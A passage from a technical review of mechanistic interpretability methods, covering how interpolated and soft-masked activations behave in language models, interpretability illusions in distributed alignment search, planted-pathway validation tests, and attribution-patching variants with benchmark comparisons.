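The model seems to respond differently to likely features, but the effect is modest. When the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a push along an even mixture of them must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as long as a push along either one to have the same effect, which is only 5% longer at $p = 2.3$. The true effect may be larger, because the candidate directions probably match the model's features imperfectly. In a toy network with known features, the exponent $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3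 to 2.6 for test directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

The difference between a clean and a corrupted activation resembles the first row of the table, since the two prompts usually differ in one property. Layers that correct random noise may therefore correct a blend less than the noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also allow for another explanation, in which the model pulls activations back towards the region that natural ones occupy, without treating individual features specially. The amount of correction would then depend more on the blend's distance from natural activations.

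### Plateaus around artificial points

If a blend were like any other model state, it should have its own plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this for a different kind of artificial activation. They used a sparse autoencoder to break real GPT-2 Small activations into features, then built new activations from other features. The better version of these matched real activations in how often features occur and the angles between them. These activations worked almost as well as real ones when used as targets for a perturbation, but as starting points they had much weaker plateaus and were about as sensitive as random points.

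In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle through two activations, ran points on it through several layers, and measured how fast the output changed as the input moved around the circle. Between two natural activations, the rate of change was low near each one and peaked in the middle. Between two artificial activations with matching statistics, the rate had no such peak. The height of the peak separated natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

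Artificial activations also tended to shrink as they passed through a layer, while natural ones grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial ones began to grow like natural ones, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as gradual correction. A blend might therefore be unnatural where it enters the network and less so in later layers. However, they didn't test blends of matched prompts. They expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of one word in slightly different contexts, and circuit discovery mostly deals with such pairs.

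### Outputs that belong to neither end

Many of these experiments would miss an output that is unlike either end's output or a blend of the two. Shinkle and Heimersheim, for example, plot an output's distance from one end's output divided by the sum of its distances from both. If the outputs at the two ends are (0, 0) and (2, 0), then (1, 0) and (1, 5) both score 0.5, even though (1, 5) is far from both ends and from the line between them.

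In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) blended the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and put the result in a prompt as if it were a word. When asked whether the blend is red, Llama 3 moved smoothly from yes to no as the blend shifted from apples to bananas. It accepted every blend as a fruit. When asked for the most common colour, it answered red at the apple end, yellow at the banana end and green in between. Mistral and the first Gemma model did likewise. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models recognise a fruit between the two with a colour of its own.

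Simple averaging could also explain it, since unripe apples and bananas are both green. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Bananas | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

Green is the top answer in the average without any new concept, so a new top answer is not enough to show that the model has entered a third state. That would require the probability of green to rise above its value at both ends. The same ambiguity arises in circuit analysis. The logit difference between "John" and "Mary" does not show whether a blend has made a third name more likely than either, but the KL divergence would at least reflect that change.

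### How one head interacts with the rest

The experiments so far move the whole residual stream at one position. Vaidyanathan and colleagues come closer to circuit discovery by moving one attention head at a time. Write $Y(C, K)$ for the output at the corner of their parallelogram where the head is clean (C) and everything that bypasses it is corrupted (K), and likewise for the other corners. The interaction is the head's effect in the clean run minus its effect in the corrupted run:

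$$\text{INT} = \left[Y(C, C) - Y(K, C)\right] - \left[Y(C, K) - Y(K, K)\right]$$

Corrupting one of the heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object task lowers the logit difference by 0.29 in the clean run, while restoring that head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58. The interaction is therefore −2.28.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that two distances and a curvature limit the interaction:

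$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\nabla^2 \Psi$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear over the parallelogram, and small if the two prompts produce nearly the same activations. On subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only switches one word between singular and plural, the two ways of patching ranked the heads almost identically. The correlation was 0.996, compared with 0.15 for indirect objects with three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium.

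They then moved the patched activation of six GPT-2 Small heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the average interaction grew roughly linearly. If the head has moved a fraction $t$ of the way, the distance in the formula is $t\,\delta_M$, so linear growth means the relevant curvature is about the same all along the path. A single sharp boundary would put most of it in one place. By this measure, blending one head at $z = 0.7$ gives about 30% of the interaction that full removal does. But these are averages over many prompts, and they could still look linear if each prompt had a jump at a different point.

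Moving many heads together also introduces interactions between them. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than the 6.19 sum of the separate effects. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, so corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

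Even the sign of a soft mask's gradient can therefore depend on the other masks. As a rough illustration, suppose the interaction between the two groups grows linearly as the circuit's masks fall together from 1 to 0. The other heads' contribution then falls from 1.44 to −1.08, crossing zero at $z \approx 0.43$. The gradient would push a search to keep the other heads when the circuit's masks are above that value and to remove them when the masks are below it.

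Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 test networks compiled from hand-written programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was practically zero. A search method can therefore do well on such networks without being tested much on interactions.

### What a mask encounters

A simple curve shows what a plateau and a boundary do to a trainable mask. Let $R$ be how far the output has moved from clean to corrupted, as a fraction of the whole distance, and suppose

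$$R = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{0.5 - z}{0.05}\right)$$

| $z$ | $R$ | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.05 |

Masks of 0.8 and 1 give practically the same output, so a gradient at either value is of little use for predicting the effect of removal, as with the earlier loss that was flat at both ends. This is one reason for averaging gradients along a path. Between 0.55 and 0.45, a small change in the mask moves the output most of the way to the other answer.

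With a sparsity penalty, the mask value decreases along the plateau until lowering it further would raise the loss more than it reduces the penalty. If the loss is $R$ itself and the penalty is $0.2z$, the mask settles at about $z = 0.73$. This value depends on where the boundary is and how heavy the penalty is. It doesn't mean that the model uses 73% of the edge, because the output at 0.73 is within about 1% of the output at 1. Random draws also help here, since some fall near the boundary.

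The curve describes one mask that controls a whole activation. In Edge Pruning, each edge carries only a small part of a component's input, so changing one mask may not be enough to reach a boundary. Suppose 100 edges contribute equally, and replace $z$ in the formula with the average of their masks. Removing one edge from the full model changes $R$ by about 0.00001. When the other masks average 0.5, removing the same edge changes $R$ by 0.05, about 5,000 times as much. An edge can therefore look irrelevant at the start of a search and decisive later because the other masks have changed.

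We might also expect softer boundaries in circuit discovery than in the plateau experiments. Both versions of an indirect-object prompt end in "to", so their activations at the last token should be nearly identical after the first layer. Attention heads bring information about the names to that token in later layers, which leaves fewer MLPs to sharpen the difference. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated after layer 7 of a 28-layer model instead of after layer 1, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump.

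A soft mask also disturbs the network repeatedly. The plateau experiments change only one activation, and all later layers can correct it. Edge Pruning mixes corrupted values into every component's input, so the next set of masks can undo whatever one MLP corrects.

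## Whether leaving the natural distribution changes the conclusion

An unnatural state misleads a researcher only if the model produces its answer there through a mechanism it doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues' hidden-pathway example shows that this can happen in a three-unit network. Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether it happens in real language models, mostly for interventions that swap an activation's component along one trained direction. Applying that evidence to soft masks requires further argument.

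### A direction with no effect joined to a dormant one

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Boundless DAS extends, trains a direction $v$ of length 1. To patch along it, the researcher takes the activation's component along $v$ from another prompt and leaves the rest alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \left[v \cdot (h' - h)\right] v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the one from the other prompt. If the output changes as though some concept in the prompt had changed, this suggests but does not prove that the model stores the concept along $v$.

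*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can be wrong. Its toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The output therefore comes entirely from the third.

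Patching from input 5 into input 1 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which joins the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5, although the third unit is still 1. This happens because the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, activates the second unit, which the network never uses.

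In each GPT-2 Small MLP, a matrix compresses the 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction in the layer-8 MLP to carry the order of the two names in an indirect-object prompt, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. They trained another direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows the average fall in the logit difference, where 100% means it fell to zero.

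| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that later layers can't read, and copying the whole activation doesn't reproduce the effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, and its effect was stronger than that of the one in the original MLP. They therefore expect such directions in almost any MLP that sits between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons will vary with that information, and its output matrix can write in nearly any direction.

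### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. They apply the test in the table's last row to the toy network's third unit, which carries the input to the output. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives 5, but patching along the second part alone gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

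Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint about the low flip rate, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so one component that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

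The reply shows that an effect disappearing when the disconnected part is removed isn't enough to prove an illusion. It doesn't explain why copying the whole MLP activation fails to move the answer in the same direction. One possible explanation is that the MLP contains two representations of name order whose effects cancel, and patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't exclude this but find it implausible that every such MLP would contain a cancelling pair.

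### Planting pathways to get a ground truth

Neither side could check its interpretation against the truth, because nobody knows exactly which computation GPT-2 uses. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit reads a direction $u$ in the input $x$ of a later MLP:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot x$ past $b$ switches the unit on.

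They planted 24 such units at a time, with one of four kinds of output. Silent pathways write directly to the scores of possible answers. Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64. In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The model predicts "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" in the other. Each intervention changes one activation to try to switch the answer. Some interventions copy the whole activation from another prompt, some add an average difference at up to five times its usual strength, and others swap the component along a DAS direction.

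Liu and Chen label an intervention by comparing its results when the pathways are on and when they are off. Suppose an intervention should change "he" to "she". If "she" scores 2 higher than "he" with the pathways on, but 1 lower with them off, the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success. If "she" scores higher both times, the model's own computation was enough. They ran 1,405,500 interventions over 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

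### Distance at the patched site

Liu and Chen then asked whether distance from natural activations at the patched site could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is farther from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine success. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes have distances 1 and 3 and two genuine ones have distances 2 and 4, the wrong-mechanism success is farther away in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the genuine successes tend to be farther away.

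On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance to a flat patch fitted through nearby ones both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62 on any task.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in activations flip the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. They calibrated each unit so that exceeding its natural range by one standard deviation would shift the logit difference by about 3. Weaker pathways would need larger changes and might be easier to detect by distance.

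Distance was more useful across all interventions, successful or not. It identified those where more than half of the final logit difference came from planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84. Large interventions are more likely to activate a hidden pathway, but many of them don't produce the intended answer.

Distance thresholds also produce many false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set each distance threshold low enough to flag 90% of the harmful interventions. The same thresholds flagged at least 93% of interventions that moved the activation only in directions with no effect.

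### Clamping the later layers

Their alternative test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, layer by layer, and calculate

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{logit difference lost through clamping}}{\text{typical logit difference on natural prompts}}$$

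If an intervention shifts the output towards "she" by 4 and clamping reduces that shift to 1, clamping has removed 3. When a typical natural difference is also 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A change in a direction that no later neuron responds to has no effect, so it scores 0 however large it is.

The table compares the AUROCs on the gender task. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed pathways, which push single units outside their natural range. The last column shows the AUROCs after each layer's activations are projected onto a flat patch through nearby natural ones, to catch unusual combinations.

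| Model | Distance, visible | Clamping, visible | Distance, in-range | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Across both tasks, clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways. The setup partly guarantees these high scores, because a silent unit's natural range is just 0, so clamping it is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen obtained the labels. They call the visible pathways a sanity check and regard the in-range results as the real test. In that test, clamping alone scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Projection helped on both Pythia models, but no method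 reliably beat chance on the gender task with Qwen.

### What training does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, visible pathways contributed more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of the successes, compared with 6% to 25% for in-range pathways. The strength of the model's own mechanism seems to matter too. On the "is" or "are" task, where GPT-2 has a strong natural signal, visible pathways accounted for at most 7% of its successes and 17% to 76% of those in the larger models.

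Training rewards a direction for changing the answer, regardless of how it does so, so gradient descent tends towards a planted unit if that unit is easier to trigger than the model's own mechanism. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the pathways' share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A direction that used the model's own mechanism therefore existed, but ordinary training had found the shortcut instead.

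*Whose Effect Is It?*, by Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), gives a geometric reason to expect something similar without planted pathways. Suppose an activation changes by (1, 0) between two prompts and the output is the sum of its two coordinates. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because the patch also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts. If the output is instead the second coordinate alone, copying the whole activation does nothing, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by 0.5. This case has the same form as the illusion of Makelov and colleagues.

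An objective that rewards larger effects favours these halfway directions. In six unmodified models with up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions changed the answer significantly more than copying the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Most of this excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training each direction to match the effect of copying the whole activation.

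A larger effect doesn't by itself prove that an intervention uses a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen tested whether interventions on unmodified models rely on such pathways, and found almost no reliance in GPT-2 and Pythia. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions lost more than a typical logit difference under clamping. The exception occurred in Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred training from using the direction that DAS had found and the one or four directions along which activations vary most. About 30% of successful interventions on the "is" or "are" task then depended on neurons outside their natural range.

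These low figures rule out less than they seem to, because on planted pathways the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the visible cases but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a change that works through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that freezing the later attention patterns removed 58% of the total excess in their models.

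### Whether a soft mask has the same freedom

A trained soft mask is also an optimized intervention, but neither Liu and Chen nor Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one, so what follows is inference from their results and from how masks work.

A single mask has much less freedom than a DAS direction because it can only move an activation along the line between its clean and corrupted values. In the toy network, every blend of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) has 0 as its middle value, so no mask on the whole layer can switch on the dormant unit.

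Many masks together can still activate a dormant direction. Suppose two edges cancel along that direction on the clean prompt, like the earlier pair of components, and both contribute 0 on the corrupted prompt. The direction is inactive in both natural runs, but a search that keeps one edge and removes the other activates it. With thousands of edges, there may be many such combinations.

The direction is most active when one mask is 1 and the other is 0, so most of the freedom seems to come from giving each edge its own mask. Searches that run only binary circuits have this freedom too. Fractional masks add to it when later layers respond to intermediate values but not to either endpoint, as in the earlier two-ReLU bump.

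DAS also usually trains for a changed answer, while Edge Pruning and *SafeSeek* (2026), which searches for circuits behind safety behaviour, train masks to reproduce the full model's output. Setting every mask to 1 already matches that output perfectly, without any hidden pathway, and overshooting it counts as an error. Masks should therefore be less prone to the problem.

However, the sparsity penalty forces the search to remove edges, and a hidden pathway could compensate for their contribution. A result from Tanyel and Ayvaz suggests that a fixed target is not enough to prevent this. They trained directions to produce the full effect of changing the prompt, including at sites that normally carry only part of it. The effect of the trained directions exceeded that of the whole activation by a median of 9% of the full effect, compared with 11% for the usual objective. A sparse circuit trained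 to reproduce the whole model's output also has a fixed target, so it could have the same problem.

Perhaps the closest direct evidence comes from Drori's pruning experiments, which produced circuits that performed a task the model had never learned. Choosing what to keep can therefore be enough to create new behaviour. But Drori used binary masks and trained them on the task's answers rather than on the model's own output.

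The planted-pathway method could test soft masks directly. Researchers would plant units that stay inactive on both the clean and the corrupted prompts, train a soft mask, and measure the KL divergence with the units on and off, before and after rounding the mask. If switching the units off raises the divergence only before rounding, the soft mask used a pathway that the final circuit doesn't need. If it also raises the divergence after rounding, the final circuit relies on a pathway that the model doesn't use on those prompts.

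### What the distance of a blend could settle

The distance measurement proposed earlier could show whether fractions make the model's states more unnatural than binary patching does, but not whether the search chose the wrong edges. A blend may lie far from natural activations only in directions that later layers ignore, or lie close to them and still trigger a hidden pathway, as many of the wrong-mechanism successes did. A small distance at one site is also weak evidence that later layers are in natural states, because several ordinary-looking inputs can combine there in an unusual way.

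A more direct check would be to take the masks from the middle of a search, remove a sample of edges one at a time, and measure how much each removal changes the loss. Researchers would then repeat the measurement twice, once with later neurons clamped to their natural ranges and once with attention patterns frozen. If the same edges are important each time, the search probably isn't relying on unnatural activity of these kinds, even if the blends are far from anything the model normally computes. If the ranking changes, the affected edges need a closer look, though freezing attention can also change the ranking by disabling a mechanism that the model really uses.

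## Whether the path of interpolation changes component scores

Fractional states also occur in methods that, instead of training a mask, score every component or edge from gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones. Several of these methods compute the gradients at blends of a clean and a corrupted state, so the network's behaviour on those blends affects which edges enter the circuit.

### From one gradient to an average

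Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching in 2023 as a fast substitute for patching edges one at a time. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$. The edge's score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, computed on the clean prompt. The score estimates how much patching would change the loss if the loss kept changing at its initial rate. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model.

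The estimate fails where the loss is flat at the clean activation. Suppose a unit outputs $\min(1, a)$, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 0$ on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at $a = 2$ is 0, so the unit gets a score of 0. If the loss is the KL divergence, every edge gets a score of 0 because the slope of that loss is zero at the full model.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring the inputs of a network. They average the gradient over $m$ points on a straight line between the two prompts:

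$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer. If $a$ changes in proportion to the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes at those values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is $0.4 \times (0 - 2) = -0.8$. The true effect is −1, and using more steps would bring the score closer to that value.

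On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found this way were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching. The gap was large for subject-verb agreement. Attribution patching missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task needs, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the full model's performance, while circuits chosen by exact patching passed 80%.

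More accurate estimates of each edge's effect don't explain the improvement very well. When Hanna and colleagues compared both sets of scores with those from exact patching, the total errors were nearly the same. The averaged scores correlated better with the exact scores but matched their ranking more closely only among roughly the top 50 edges.

### Blending embeddings or activations

Hanna and colleagues' version blends only the input embeddings. Every component then computes its output from the blended embeddings, and no later activations are overwritten. The blended embedding is still unnatural because, like the earlier mixtures of "apples" and "bananas", it doesn't belong to any word.

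Marks and colleagues (2024) instead blend the internal activations. They set a layer's outputs to a mixture of their clean and corrupted values, run the later layers on that mixture, and repeat this for each layer. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of layers.

The choice can change the scores because activations need not move in proportion to the embeddings. Suppose two components contribute $a$ and $b$, both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, and the output is $ab$. The output rises from 0 to 1 whatever happens in between. Blending both activations at the same rate gives each component half the credit. But if blending the embeddings by a fraction $\alpha$ produces $a = \alpha$ and $b = \alpha^2$, the credit changes:

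| Path from corrupted to clean | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both activations at the same rate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Blended embeddings | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| $a$ first, then $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blended embeddings, edge-score formula | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

In the first three rows, each component gets the gradient multiplied by its own movement, added up along the path. The endpoints fix the total, and the path decides how the components share it. (This holds for components that work side by side. Two components in sequence carry the same change, and adding their scores would count it twice.)

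The last row uses the formula of Hanna and colleagues, which multiplies an ordinary average of the gradients by the whole difference in activation. This ignores that $b$ changes slowly at first and quickly later, so even the total is wrong. A straight path for the embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores of the edges inside the model add up to the right total.

Hanna and colleagues found that their version and that of Marks and colleagues produced about equally faithful circuits. They also tested a third version, from the AutoCircuit library's code, which mixes every component's current output with its corrupted output in the same forward pass. This is equivalent to running Edge Pruning with all the masks set to the same value. This third version, the most like a soft mask, was generally the weakest, doing worse than blended embeddings on every task except indirect objects.

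Their most revealing comparison averaged two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the corrupted run, and used no blends. Integrated gradients with five steps beat this baseline only on subject-verb agreement, and with two steps they did worse. For the unit $\min(1, a)$, the two slopes are 0 and 1, and their average gives exactly the right score of −1, but only because the corner is halfway along the path. If a loss is flat at both ends and changes only in the middle, the two-run average is 0 however large the effect.

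### The benchmark results

The MIB benchmark includes both kinds of path. Arad and colleagues report the scores below from MIB's private test set. As in the earlier benchmark table, the scores are distances from the full model, so lower is better. The last two tasks are school science questions.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | Blended embeddings | Blended activations |
|---|---|---|---|
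| Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Indirect objects, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
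| Easy science, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Neither path is consistently better. Blended activations are slightly ahead in four rows, blended embeddings are ahead in three, and the other four are ties. The only large gaps are on science questions with Llama, where blended activations do much worse. Attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, matches or beats both in several rows, including the hardest task.

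On the benchmark's second measure, a circuit scores higher the more strongly it performs the task, even if it outperforms the full model. Blended embeddings score higher than blended activations in nine of the eleven settings and tie in one. On indirect objects in Gemma, the scores are 3.20 and 2.07. The better path therefore depends partly on whether a researcher wants to reproduce the model's behaviour or find the parts that support the right answer.

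A third set of results comes from small transformers whose true circuits are known. Blended activations score 0.81, attribution patching 0.73, blended embeddings 0.71 and random circuits 0.44, where higher is better. This is the best evidence for blending activations rather than embeddings, though small networks built around a known circuit may be easier to score than language models.

Newer entries improve results by combining paths or changing how they select edges. One averages the scores from attribution patching and both kinds of integrated gradients. Adding Edge Pruning scores to that average lowers the distance on multiple choice in Qwen to 0.04. Another entry keeps the integrated-gradient scores but discards edges whose score changes sign when it resamples the training prompts. It also assembles the circuit differently. This entry matches or beats both paths on indirect objects in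 three of the four models, but its distance on multiple choice in Llama is 0.45. In that setting, edge selection matters far more than the choice between interpolating embeddings and activations, which changes the distance by 0.01.

### One head or every component at once

Both paths in the benchmark move many components together. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) contrasts these paths with one that moves a single attention head from its clean to its corrupted value while activations the head does not influence stay clean. The one-edge identity then applies, and the average gradient along the path gives the exact effect of patching that head.

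In the example with output $ab$, moving $a$ from 1 to 0 while $b$ stays at 1 lowers the output by 1, and so does moving $b$ while $a$ stays at 1. Each score is correct for its own intervention, but the two scores add up to 2, and corrupting both components lowers the output by only 1. A joint path divides that decrease between the components, so neither score equals the effect of patching one component by itself.

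Zhang and Wang measured how closely several methods reproduced exact patching. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The curvature correction adds a second-derivative term to attribution patching. It uses derivatives only at the starting activation when run with one step, and also at four blends when run with five.

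| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-head path, 10 steps | Curvature, 1 step | Curvature, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, later years | 44.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 17.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

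The blended points contain useful information about the effect of a single head. The one-step correction leaves most of the error on GPT-2's indirect objects and more than doubles the error on Pythia's, while five steps do much better on both.

The remaining errors are harder to explain. The identity is exact, so with enough steps the one-head path should reproduce exact patching, and Zhang and Wang treat it as the upper limit on accuracy. Yet on Pythia's indirect objects its error is 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. A very sharp jump in the output could slow the convergence, or the code may not hold fixed everything the argument assumes.

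Exact scores also take much more compute, because each head needs its own path. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. A joint path takes ten passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads.

Exact one-head effects may not be the best scores for a circuit search. The final test removes thousands of edges together, and exact one-edge patching did badly on that test in Qwen. A joint path includes interactions between components, so it estimates the effect of a single head poorly but may better predict what happens when most of the model is corrupted.

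### Bending the path around flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path wastes steps where the gradient is nearly zero. For an edge they examined on the indirect-object task, the first and last fifths of the path were flat, much like the plateaus around real activations. Their method chooses its own route:

1. Start at the clean activation.
2. Run the model and measure the squared distance between its output and the output it gives with the corrupted activation.
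3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the current activation, and take a step of length 1 in the direction that reduces it fastest.
4. Repeat for five steps, average the loss gradients at the points visited, and multiply by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations.

The table gives results for GPT-2 Small circuits with 2.5% of the edges. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers.

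| Method | Indirect objects | Time | Later years | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 56.9% | 13 s | 96.3% | 12 s |
| Straight path | 62.4% | 50 s | 97.6% | 44 s |
| Bent path | 80.1% | 233 s | 99.8% | 211 s |

The 17.7-point gain on indirect objects is the largest that Zhang and colleagues report. On a gender-bias task, the bent path scored 92.7% and the straight path 90.8%. The bent path takes nearly five times as long.

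However, a flat stretch is not an error in itself. The output of $\min(1, a)$ doesn't change between $a = 2$ and $a = 1$, so a slope of 0 is correct there. The exact average slope over the whole path is 0.5, which gives the true effect of −1. If a method samples only points below 1, its average slope is 1, and multiplying by the full difference gives −2, twice the true effect. Flat stretches cause errors when a method takes so few samples that it misses the steep part, and taking more samples would fix this without changing the path.

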